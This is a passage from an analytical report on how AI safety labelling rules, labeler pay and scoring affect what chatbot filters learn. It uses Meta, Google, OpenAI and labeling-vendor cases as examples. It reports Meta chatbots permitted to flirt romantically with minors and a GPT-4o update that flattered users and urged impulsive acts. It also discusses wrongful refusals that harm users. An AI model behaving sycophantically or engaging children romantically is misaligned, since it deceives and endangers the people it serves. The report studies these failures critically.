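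A contractor who followed these rules and saw a chatbot flirt with a fourteen-year-old would have labelled the answer acceptable. Any scoring system would have counted flagging it as an error. The document cautioned that the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers. That is defensible for rules about blocking, which need a minimum standard. But a labeller records only whether an answer meets that minimum, so a barely tolerated answer gets the same label as a good one.

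Meta confirmed that the document was real. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and the company removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had raised and declined to share the new version. Even if the passages were a mistake, they had got past three departments, and it was reporters who prompted the correction. Commenting on the leak, Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best available documentation of how AI systems should behave and asked the labs to be more open about them. Meta's case supports him, because anyone outside the company could have spotted the problem quickly.

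Court documents later showed some of the pressure on the people setting the policy. New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta over harm to children, and a filing made public in January 2026 included internal messages. Reuters described them in a report carried by DZRH News, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18, which he didn't think "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. According to a summary of a meeting that February, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame the subject around choice and non-censorship. In March one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group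 had refused, "stating Mark decision". Two people had already told Reuters, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that Zuckerberg complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that.

Meta disputes the state's reading. Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. Both sides may be right, because a ban on "explicit" conversations still permits romantic ones, which is roughly what the leaked standards allowed. But the messages Reuters quoted don't connect the February meeting to the clause about children, so that link is an inference.

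Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) relays a warning from a reader with long experience in a large company that a middle manager's claim about what the chief executive said is not the same as the chief executive saying it. The warning is fair, and it also applies inside the company, where the employee who lost the argument over parental controls seems to have known only second-hand who decided it.

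Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026 while it built a new version. On August 6, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered the company to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). According to DW, Meta has pledged to appeal.

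### Google's rules on what raters may skip and what counts

Rules also determine who judges an item. Until December 2024, contractors who rated Gemini's answers through the vendor GlobalLogic could skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise" to rate it, such as in coding or math. Engadget reported that they then received new guidance: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if its content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the item to someone better qualified.

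Google replied that accuracy need not suffer, because raters would judge only what they understood, which could be the formatting. That is a good answer for formatting but not for safety, because the harm often lies in the part that a layperson can't follow. A rater who knows no toxicology can truthfully report that the answer to the venom question is clear and well organized. The note about missing expertise protects the label only if somebody reads it before combining the ratings, and a rater under a time limit may not write a useful one. Google's explanation may be the whole reason for the change, but the change also spares a company the cost and delay of finding a specialist.

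The Guardian reported in 2025 that raters had also learned of a rule that a model does not commit a violation when it repeats a user's own hate speech. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a model can't translate an abusive letter, or explain why a word is a slur, without repeating some of it. But someone who wants help polishing an abusive message also supplies the words, so a rule based on where the words came from treats both kinds of request the same way.

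According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google told the newspaper, much as it had in 2024, that the ratings measure its systems and don't directly change them. But a labelling rule can distort a measurement too. Once repetition stops counting as hate speech, the measured rate of hate speech falls immediately, even though the model's answers haven't changed. A manager who sees only the rate could mistake this for progress.

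### OpenAI's testers and the users who liked the model

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, already had a good rule discouraging sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Even so, on April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

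OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the standard automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. Some of the experienced staff who tested the model said that it "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

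The Model Spec did not help because nothing in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company was researching emotional reliance, but did not use that research in deciding whether to launch. So an unwritten rule about which evidence could stop a release outweighed the written rule about how the model should behave. Someone setting up labelling should check for written rules that no test covers, because a product team will give them little weight compared with a metric it watches every day.

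OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, as saying the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in using feedback from users. None of this proves a commercial motive. Users' approval is a sensible goal, but it also keeps them coming back, so the company's own interest made the numbers easier to believe.

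### The case for listening to product staff

OpenAI's decision was also more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because few models would ever be released if one tester's unease could stop them. The newsletter Interconnects points out that models often feel odd during development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on impressions feels risky.

The same goes for rules about blocking. Wrongful blocks harm users, and product staff usually see the harm first. They read the complaints and know, for example, when a nurse gave up after a third refusal to discuss a dose. A safety team that is accountable only for incidents has little reason to look for such cases. Users' complaints helped narrow Anthropic's first biology rules for Fable 5. Even at Meta, Zuckerberg reportedly wanted, in part, to let adults have "racier" conversations, which a company can reasonably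 decide to allow. The argument for letting users choose is much weaker when the user is a child.

Product staff should be able to propose any change to the labelling rules, as long as someone else can check the proposal.

### Telling a justified loosening from a conflicted one

For any change to the rules, ask who proposed it, what evidence came with it and who could have refused it.

A rule change isn't suspect just because the product team proposed it, but the proposal is likely to lack evidence about the dangerous requests the current rule catches. For example, fifty complaints about blocked chemistry homework show that the rule catches innocent students, but not how many dangerous requests it catches. Reviewers can fill this gap by sampling the items whose label would change under the new wording and counting how many are harmless and how many are not. They can also check whether deadline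 pressure is affecting their judgment by asking whether they would accept the same evidence a month after the launch.

A reviewer's power to refuse a change matters most and is the easiest to fake. A reviewer who has never refused one, or whose manager is responsible for the launch date, probably doesn't have that power. Meta's document showed that approval by many departments isn't a substitute, because each department may assume that another has checked the difficult clause.

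The cases look like this on the public record:

| Change | Who proposed it | Evidence offered | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: romantic chat with minors allowed | Unknown; leadership reportedly wanted fewer restrictions | None made public; a principle of choice and non-censorship | Several departments signed off; safety staff objected to parts of the companion product |
| Google: no skipping of specialist prompts | Unknown | None made public; Google said raters would judge only what they understood | Unknown; raters had little room to skip |
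| OpenAI: GPT-4o update of April 2025 | The teams improving ChatGPT | Good evaluations and A/B results, with no test for sycophancy | Expert testers could object but not block |
| Anthropic: narrower biology filter of August 2026 | Anthropic, after complaints from users | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks; no published rate of missed harms | Unknown; experts inside and outside the company commented on the rules |

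Anthropic's change does best, mainly because the company published a reason and a number. It would still not meet the standard for evidence, because outsiders can see only the benefit. The same questions apply when a rule becomes stricter, since broad blocking can also help a company meet a launch date, as it did for Fable 5 in June.

### Give the rules an owner and a log

The person who owns the rules should not also be responsible for a launch target. The owner's manager, bonus and performance review shouldn't depend on the release date or on usage, and product staff shouldn't be able to edit the rules. The owner also needs real power to say no. At the credit rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied, a separate team produced more cautious estimates, but the agency doesn't seem to have acted on them.

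Separating the roles reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the owner of the labelling rules still works for the company and may hold its shares. Senior executives will sometimes overrule the owner, and occasionally they will be right. To do so, they should have to sign the decision themselves and give a reason, and the exception should lapse after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless they renew it. A message from someone else saying that an executive has decided should not be enough. In a firm too small to separate the roles, an outside adviser can countersign any rule change that affects what the safeguards block.

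Each change then goes into a log with the following entries:

- the old and new wording, and the date
- who proposed the change, and the reason they gave
- the evidence on missed harms and on wrongful blocks
- who approved it, who objected and why
- any launch or contract that the change would affect

Many rule changes are easy to miss. In Sofia, Ali answered labelers' questions about the car project in a chat channel. If a supervisor answers "let those through for now", every labeler in the channel has a new rule, whatever the official document contains. The log should include such answers too, and a vendor's contract should require the vendor to report those its own managers give. A weekly review of the channel would catch most of them.

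Publishing the rules is another safeguard. A developer may have to withhold details that would help someone evade a filter, but it shouldn't withhold a clause about flirting with children on those grounds.

### Ask for two verdicts

A labeler who follows a rule they think is wrong hides their objection, and one who ignores it corrupts the label. The remedy is to ask labelers both whether an item breaks the rule as written and whether they would block it if the choice were theirs. Only the first answer becomes training data, while the second is used as evidence about the rule.

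Under Meta's standards, a conscientious contractor would have answered "no violation" and then "I would block this". One such pair may only reflect personal taste. But suppose, with invented figures, that labelers give both verdicts on 1,000 items and would block 40 that the rules allow. If those 40 are scattered across the rulebook, this is ordinary disagreement, but if 31 of them fall under one clause, the owner should reread that clause the same day. When the rules repeatedly make labelers block items they consider harmless, product staff get better evidence of wrongful blocks than they would from a folder of complaints.

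The employer still influences the second verdict. People who have worked under a rule for months get used to it, and the agents in the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman stayed biased even in private. It helps to collect some second verdicts from people who have never read the rules. Nobody should score the second verdict or tie pay to it, or labelers will start guessing which opinion the customer prefers. Labelers also need to know roughly what the labels are for, which Ali did not know. A vendor can tell them this without naming the developer, for example by saying that a label will train a filter for a public chatbot.

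Asking a second question takes time, so asking it for a random tenth of the items is probably enough. A developer that follows Coyne's advice to separate fact from policy can instead make the second question a factual one, such as whether the answer would help someone cause serious harm.

### Relabel a fixed set at every change

The log shows what people intended a rule change to do. A team can measure its actual effect by having labelers judge the same set of items again each time the rules change. Since the items stay the same, any shift in the results comes from the rules or from the people applying them.

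Suppose a developer keeps a set of 400 requests and answers, most of them borderline. In March, labelers using the old rules find violations in 124 of them (31%). In June the developer issues new rules, and labelers find violations in 88 (22%). The product team says the new wording only removed some needless blocks. To check, the developer has the June labelers judge the same 400 items under the old rules, and they find violations in 108.

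| Labelled in | Rules | Violations out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Old | 124 | 31% |
| June | Old | 108 | 27% |
| June | New | 88 | 22% |

The fall of nine points splits into two parts:

total fall = (old rules in March − old rules in June) + (old rules in June − new rules in June)

31 − 22 = (31 − 27) + (27 − 22) = 4 + 5

The new wording, which is the product team's explanation, accounts for five points (20 items), a little over half of the fall. The other four points (16 items) are labeler drift, a change in how people apply rules that stayed the same. Nobody decided on that change, and it isn't in any log.

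Some of the 16 items could be chance, since labelers don't give the same answer every time. Count the flips in each direction. Say that between March and June, under the old rules, 28 items went from violation to acceptable and 12 went the other way. If the flips were random, both directions would be equally likely, and the test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the total:

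(28 − 12) ÷ √(28 + 12) = 16 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 2.5

Chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. But the same net drop of 16 could come from 60 flips one way and 44 the other. The result would then be 16 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 1.6, which chance would produce about 12% of the time. That would suggest careless or confused labelling more than a lean, so it helps to record the flips as well as the totals.

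A few details of the method matter:

- **Do the old-rules pass first.** Labelers who have already studied the new rules may carry them over, and the drift will look larger than it is. The best time is the week before the new rules go out.
- **Use comparable people.** If half the March team has left, the drift includes the change of staff. Assigning items at random within a stable team helps, and so does reporting the results separately for people who took part both times.
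- **Don't reuse the labels that chose the items.** If somebody filled the set with items that labelers had flagged, some of those flags were mistakes, and a second look will correct them. The rate then falls even if nobody has changed. Take the March figure from a fresh pass after the set is complete.
- **Keep the set out of training and out of routine scoring.** Labelers who recognize the items will repeat their old answers.

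With three labelers per item, two passes over 400 items come to 2,400 judgments. At two minutes each, that is 80 hours of work, which is little compared with the work of retraining a filter that was trained on bad labels.

The split shows where the fall came from, but not whether it was good. Labelers may have drifted toward leniency because they absorbed the company's dislike of blocks, or because they were too strict in March and have since learned. A team can find out by giving the 40 items that flipped under the old rules to specialists who have no stake in the launch and don't know which way each item flipped.

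The items that changed because of the new wording need the same treatment. Suppose that 23 became acceptable and 3 became violations, for a net change of 20. If the specialists find that 19 of the 23 are harmless and 4 would give real help to someone dangerous, the new rule has removed 19 wrongful blocks but added 4 missed harms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the 4 are, since four rude jokes would matter far less than four workable routes to a nerve agent. These proportions hold only for the fixed set, because borderline items are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Still, anyone proposing to loosen a rule should provide them as evidence, and the rule's owner can ask for them before the change takes effect.

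Comparing each version of the rules only with the one before it can miss a large change made in small steps. Five changes that each lower the rate by two points may all look harmless, but together they lower it by ten. Once a year, labelers should also judge the set under the oldest version of the rules that the developer still has.

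## Set pace, pay and scoring so that careful work is worth doing

Clear labelling rules help only if the labeler reads the whole item. In many labelling jobs, a labeler who takes the time to do this can miss a target or go unpaid for the extra minutes. When pay and scoring make one answer quicker or safer to give than the other, even careless errors favor that answer and bias the labels.

### The pace that raters describe

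In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers at the vendor GlobalLogic. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the article in full. One rater began with 30 minutes for each task. About six months later, she had 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. Most adults can read two such responses in about four minutes, so the shorter limit still left time to read them but much less time to check them.

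Rachael Sawyer, who moderated violent and sexual material that Gemini produced, had ten minutes for each task and dozens of tasks a day. Rebecca Jackson-Artis heard in her first days that quality mattered more than quantity, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter chemotherapy options for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

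Similar complaints go back to Bard, Gemini's predecessor. In 2023 OSNews quoted a Bloomberg report that raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that Google's guidelines for raters included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", and that one training example concerned doses of the blood pressure drug lisinopril. That instruction makes sense for judging tone but not for judging a dose, because an answer with the wrong number can read as smoothly as one with the right number.

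Ten people at one vendor are too few to show how common this is. For their report on American data workers, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 people at 28 vendors between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. Somewhat over a third of all respondents, and more than half of those with a time target, thought the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third said they skipped or escalated tasks every week because of the time limit. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.

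TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* is good evidence that these pressures exist at many vendors, but it doesn't reliably show how many labelers face them or how many labels are worse as a result. The organizers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance had more reason to reply. On the form, the organizers told respondents that one aim was to support organizations "working to build worker power". The summary also overstates some of the results. It reports that 87% regularly get tasks they lack the training for, but this includes people to whom it happens about once a month, and 46% said it happened at least weekly. Nobody compared the labels of rushed workers with those of unhurried ones.

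The interviews are more useful for showing how the pay works. A Telus worker said they had five minutes to check a YouTube video that could run for three hours, and believed that anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. A former worker at Outlier, another labelling platform, said that tasks expired at the time limit and then paid nothing.

The average time per item is a bad limit on paid time, even if the vendor calculates it honestly. Suppose four items in five take 4 minutes each and the fifth takes 20, for an average of 7.2 minutes. If the vendor pays for actual time up to that limit, the labeler is paid for 4 minutes on each short item and 7.2 on the long one. That averages 4.64 paid minutes for every 7.2 minutes of work, which reduces a wage of $16 an hour to about $10.30. The labeler can get back to $16 only by skimming the long items, and may then miss harmful content on the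 last page.

### How a long day changes what inspectors find

No published study seems to have measured how workload affects safety labels, but a good one covers restaurant inspectors, who also compare what they see with written rules and record violations. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analyzed 12,017 food safety inspections in Alaska and two US counties. Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and 5.0% fewer when a visit might run past the end of their usual shift.

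Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment on different occasions, which rules out the obvious alternative explanation that inspectors leave cleaner kitchens until later. The visits weren't assigned at random, so early and late visits could still differ in some other way.

The effects are small on any one visit but add up over a day. An average inspection took about an hour and produced 2.4 citations. An inspector starting a fourth visit after three hours of inspecting would cite about 11% fewer violations than on the first, or roughly one fewer for every four such visits.

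Haste and fatigue both seem to contribute. Visits got 3.1% shorter with each hour inspectors had already worked, and they found fewer violations per hour on site, which suggests that they were tired as well as hurrying. When a visit might make inspectors late getting home, it was 4.3% shorter, but the rate at which they found violations didn't change detectably, so they apparently worked as well as usual and left sooner.

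At the end of a shift, inspectors cited fewer noncritical violations, such as failures to use gloves properly. Ibanez and Toffel found no sign of a drop in critical violations, which lead more directly to illness. In Alaska and one of the counties, the critical items are on the first page of the inspection report. That may not explain the difference, but putting the questions about severe harm at the top of a labelling form takes no extra effort.

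The percentages for inspectors won't carry over to labelers, who sit at a screen, judge many more items and seldom have to face the person they are judging. But the same test is easier to run on labels, because a developer can randomly assign items to each hour of the shift, which no health department can do with restaurants. If labelers then find violations in 12% of items in the first hour and 10% in the seventh, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, differences between the items can't explain the drop.

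Time targets don't always lower quality. The US patent office had long given examiners two-week quotas, which led them to rush before each deadline. Frakes and Wasserman studied a 2011 reform that added bonuses tied to daily measures of how long applications had been waiting. The rush almost disappeared, applications moved faster, and accuracy didn't fall. So a vendor can ask for steady output without harming the labels. The arrangements at GlobalLogic and Telus are riskier because they limit the time for each item, regardless of its length.

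### Which way a tired labeler errs

Fatigue made the inspectors more lenient because citing a violation takes extra work. An inspector has to notice the problem, recall the standard, decide whether the kitchen breaks it and write it up. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), the working paper that preceded their article, contrasts this with a study of eight judges who refused parole, the easier decision for a judge, more often as the day went on. Critics have argued that the order of the cases explains part of the parole result, but the reasoning that tired people drift toward whichever answer takes less effort doesn't depend on that study.

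On a typical labeling form, the quickest answer is "no violation". It takes one click, while a flag may require a category, a severity rating, a highlighted passage and a sentence of explanation, so tired labelers will miss harms. They will tend to flag harmless items instead if they have to justify every item they pass, or if supervisors review passed items but accept flags without checking them.

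Payment can also bias labelers toward finding violations. The former Outlier worker described adversarial testing in which labelers had two hours per task to make an AI system break a rule, and earned nothing if they failed. A labeler with ten minutes left is more likely to see a borderline answer as a violation. If a developer trains a filter on the results, the filter will learn to block similar answers.

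Both answers should take the labeler the same amount of work. A form can require a one-sentence explanation for every item, or for a random tenth of items, regardless of which answer the labeler gives. Adversarial testers should be paid for the two hours whether or not they break the system, and any bonus should depend on a separate person confirming the violation.

### Effort that the company can't see

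Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent for work whose quality depends on effort that the principal can't observe. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treat the company as the principal and the labeler who compares language models' answers as the agent.

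The model has three parts:

- **Effort** is the probability that the labeler treats an item carefully. On the remaining items the labeler answers at random.
- **Monitoring** means that the company checks a limited number of items and estimates the labeler's effort from them.
- **Payment** is a base sum plus a bonus that depends on the estimate. The bonus can be all-or-nothing, for passing a mark, or it can rise in proportion to measured quality.

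The company sets the terms and the labeler responds by choosing the most profitable level of effort. With an all-or-nothing bonus, a labeler keeps adding effort until

bonus × extra chance of passing = extra cost of the effort

Past that point more care costs the labeler more than it brings in.

As a result, labelers settle near the pass mark. If the mark is 80% correct and 10 items are checked, a labeler who is right 90% of the time passes about 93% of the time. With 100 checked items, the same labeler almost always passes, and could slip to 85% accuracy and still pass about 93% of the time. Checking more items gives a better estimate of accuracy, but it also lets labelers work out how much care they can safely leave out. A company that wants 90% accuracy should therefore set the mark close to 90%, rather than set it at 80% and hope people exceed it.

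Proportional pay has a mathematical advantage over an all-or-nothing bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares each scheme with an ideal in which the company sees effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall from that ideal shrinks in line with 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. In favor of the bonus, the golden questions paper by Liu and colleagues argues that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over where effort ends up.

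Both papers assume that a labeler who isn't trying answers at random. That is reasonable when the task is to pick the better of two answers in random order, but not for safety labelling, where most items are harmless and a labeler in a hurry does much better by always answering "safe". One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the job required 97% accuracy. If 2% of the items are harmful, a labeler who answers "safe" every time without reading the items scores 98%.

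For the same reason, the monitoring method that Liu and colleagues propose in *How Humans Help LLMs* won't catch this labeler. It checks whether annotators agree with themselves, since people can honestly differ about which answer is better. This exposes someone who answers at random, but not someone who always answers "safe", because those answers are perfectly consistent.

### When always answering "safe" pays

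Test items can catch that person if enough of them are harmful. Whether the threat works depends on a short calculation.

Suppose an item takes four minutes to skim and ten to read carefully, and the labeler doesn't get paid for the extra six. At $16 an hour, the starting wage for GlobalLogic's generalist raters according to the Guardian article on casilli.fr, careful reading costs the labeler $1.60 per item. Now say that 5% of items are test items and 20% of those are harmful. Always answering "safe" fails on 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of items. Skimming pays unless

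0.01 × cost of a miss > $1.60

which means that each failed test item would have to cost the labeler more than $160. In general,

break-even cost of a miss = unpaid cost of care ÷ (share of test items × harmful share of test items)

| Test items among all items | Harmful share of test items | Items on which "always safe" fails | Break-even cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1 in 100 | $160 |
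| 5% | 50% | 1 in 40 | $64 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 in 25 | $40 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 in 10 | $16 |

The calculation assumes that a careful reader never fails a test item. If careful readers catch only 80% of the harmful items, being careful protects them less, and the $160 rises to $200.

Higher wages raise the break-even proportionally, because a better-paid labeler's time costs more too. The job board AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in early December 2026. At that rate, the six minutes cost $5 and the break-even in the top row is $500, which is still ten hours' pay.

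A suspension can cost a labeler more than ten hours' pay, which no decent vendor would impose as a fine for one mistake. The median worker in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours, or $435 a week. An unpaid week's suspension after a single miss would easily outweigh the gain from skimming. If it takes three misses to trigger the suspension, each costs about $145, and skimming becomes profitable again. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, most of them without pay. But a penalty deters skimming only if labelers know what triggers it, and most respondents found the standards unclear.

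Heavy penalties also create the opposite lean. Let M be what a missed harm costs the labeler and F what a wrongful flag costs. A labeler who cares only about the penalties will flag an item when the chance that the scorer counts it as harmful exceeds

F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss and a wrongful flag carry equal penalties, the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs the labeler $435 and a wrongful flag costs $20, the threshold is about 4%, so the labeler flags nearly everything that looks slightly odd, including the pharmacology student's venom question. A developer may well want a threshold below 50%, since missing a route to a nerve agent is much worse than blocking a homework question. But it should set that threshold in the rules, where people can argue about it, rather than leave it to a vendor's suspension policy.

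All of this shrinks if the labeler is paid for the six minutes. The labeler then gives up little by working carefully, beyond the effort of concentrating, so a mild penalty is enough to discourage careless work.

### What test items can and can't catch

The golden questions paper uses its model to derive two requirements for test items. Their answers must be practically certain, because otherwise a failure may reflect honest disagreement. They must also look like ordinary items, because labelers who can recognize the tests will be careful only on those.

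Liu and colleagues tested this on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered nine questions by choosing the safer of two responses. Two of the questions were test items, and participants received a bonus for getting both right. The test items looked like the other questions for half the participants and contained an overt instruction, such as a request to select Response 1, for the other half. Among people with the disguised items, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the other questions, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the overt instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

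Disguised items therefore seem to separate careful people from careless ones better, with a gap of 11 points rather than 7. But there were only seven ordinary questions, so an 11-point gap is less than one question per person, and the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be luck. The experiment also had no group without test items or a bonus, so it can't show that either made anybody more careful.

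A more serious limit for this subject is that test items need certain answers. The seven ordinary questions had fairly clear answers too. An employer's wishes sway people mainly on borderline items, which a good test set leaves out by design. A labeler can pass every test and still lean toward the employer's wishes whenever the venom question comes up. A high score shows that a labeler is reading the items, but it doesn't prove that the labeler is independent.

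The way a company picks the items it scores labelers on can bias the scoring. Liu and colleagues suggest letting an existing reward model select the items it is most certain about. On most of the datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human answers on more than 90% of the tenth of items it was most certain about. This method is quick, but the answer key can still contain some wrong answers. If earlier labelers tended to be lenient, the reward model may have learned to be confidently lenient too, and labelers who disagree with it will lose their bonuses. Liu and colleagues recommend that human experts filter the list afterwards, and safety work should require that step.

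A labeler who spends ten minutes on each item labels about 40 a day. If 5% of these are test items, and 20% of the test items are harmful, the labeler sees one harmful test item about every two and a half days. The paper advises using a few tens of test items, or up to a hundred, because labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

### Scores that reward guessing

Many items have no certain answer, so companies often score labelers on whether they agree with the client or with other labelers. Suppose a labeler is 80% sure that an answer would help a poisoner. The client has been complaining about needless blocks, so the labeler thinks there is a 70% chance that the client would label the answer "acceptable". If the score depended on the truth, flagging the answer would be right 80% of the time. If the score depends on agreement with the client, flagging it is right 30% of the time and passing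 it 70%. The labeler therefore scores better by reporting a guess about the client's view than by reporting their own judgment of the danger.

Scoring labelers by how often they match the majority has the same effect indirectly. Each labeler tries to predict what the others will say, and the others are reading the same complaints. As everyone gets better at predicting, agreement rises and the labels carry less information about harm. A manager who watches only the agreement rate will think quality is improving.

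Economists have designed payments meant to avoid this, for example by rewarding two people only for agreeing more often than they would by chance. These can work when the item is the only thing the labelers have in common. But if labelers also share a guess about what the customer wants, the payments reward agreement based on that guess just as they reward agreement based on the item.

Scoring by agreement with the client is legitimate if the labelers' job is to apply the designers' judgment, as in OpenAI's InstructGPT work. Even then, the scorer should know more about the subject than the labeler. The former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer who wasn't one. The worker appealed without success, and managers said "it's a numbers game" and advised doing more tasks to raise the average.

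At GlobalLogic, according to one worker in the Guardian article, a second rater judged the same case, and the two held a consensus meeting if they disagreed. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing their answers. Casilli told the Guardian that working together can skew results toward people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation, though other researchers say it can also improve accuracy.

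Some arithmetic shows what a bad meeting wastes. Two labelers who are each right 80% of the time, independently, will disagree on 32% of items. If the more forceful one always wins, the final labels are right 80% of the time, and the company has paid for a second person who contributed nothing. If a third labeler settles the disagreements without knowing who said what, the result is

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 0.90

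The meeting also erases the evidence of which third of the items were in dispute, because the record afterwards shows agreement on all of them. An employer's wishes can most easily influence the labels on the disputed ones.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares four changes for a batch of 1,000 items, again assuming that careful work takes ten minutes per item and pays $16 an hour. The costs exclude management and writing test items.

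| Change | Pressure it relieves | What it can't fix | Rough extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all the time an item takes | The reward for skimming | A wish to please the employer | $1,600 for six more paid minutes per item |
| A free "cannot tell" answer | Forced guesses outside a labeler's knowledge | Confident mistakes | About $420 if specialists at $50 an hour take 5% of items |
| Test items set by outsiders, raised from 5% to 20% of the work | Answering without reading; a key that favors the client | A lean on borderline items | About $530 |
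| Sealed first answers, with a third labeler for disputes | Deference to the louder colleague | A lean that all three share | About $850, the same as a five-minute meeting of two people on each disputed item |

Paying for time is the most expensive change and should come first. A vendor that relies on test items alone may look cheaper, but only because its labelers either work the six minutes unpaid or skip them. Hourly pay with a strict limit per item amounts to piecework, so the contract should state what happens to a labeler who takes twelve minutes over a five-minute item. Some people will dawdle, and one Outlier user quoted in the golden questions paper complained about colleagues who "tried to cheat and scam the system". A manager can deal with this by checking weekly averages and scores on test items, without timing every answer. Flat pay removes a reason to skip the reading, but it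 won't remove loyalty to an employer, as the experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman showed.

Labelers can freely choose "cannot tell" only if it doesn't lower their pay or score. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing. If "cannot tell" also earns nothing, labelers do better by guessing, because even a coin toss earns half a point on average. If it earns 0.7 points, they do better by choosing it whenever they are less than 70% sure. The company then has to send these items to somebody better qualified. If it drops them, the filter gets no examples of the hardest cases, and if it counts them as "safe", harmful items will again be missed. Labelers who choose "cannot tell" on test items with obvious answers are probably avoiding work.

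The people who write the test items decide what the labelers will treat as correct, so they shouldn't report to the product team or to the vendor whose work they are grading. They still have to apply the developer's labelling rules, or they would be punishing labelers for following instructions. Within those rules, they can write items that labelers will probably get wrong if they skim. Some harmful items should look innocent for the first page, and some harmless ones should open with alarming words, so that labelers can't rely on the opening to judge either kind. The score should show missed harms and wrongful blocks separately.

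Sealed answers need only a small change to the software. Each labeler submits a verdict and a one-line reason before seeing anyone else's. Discussion afterward is often worthwhile, since one person may have noticed a detail, such as a dose, that the other overlooked. Anyone who then changes an answer should cite something in the item or in the rules, and the system should keep both versions. If colleagues change their answers after most meetings with one labeler and give weak reasons, the supervisor has reason to watch that labeler.

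## Protect labelers who see harmful material or object to a label

Even labelers with enough paid time can give bad labels if months of viewing violent or sexual material have changed how they react to it, or if they are afraid to say a rule is wrong. Researchers have measured how such material affects people's health, but they know much less about how it affects their decisions.

### What surveys of moderators found

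Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review posts on social media and gaming platforms. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, so the results don't just reflect the people with the most to complain about. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress on the CORE-10, a ten-question measure scored from 0 to 40, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. The average CORE-10 score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 in an earlier sample of the general population.

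Moderators who saw upsetting material every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less often scored about the same as the weekly or monthly group. This is a reason to arrange the work so that nobody sees such material daily. But the survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone already in distress may find more content distressing, so cause and effect could run both ways.

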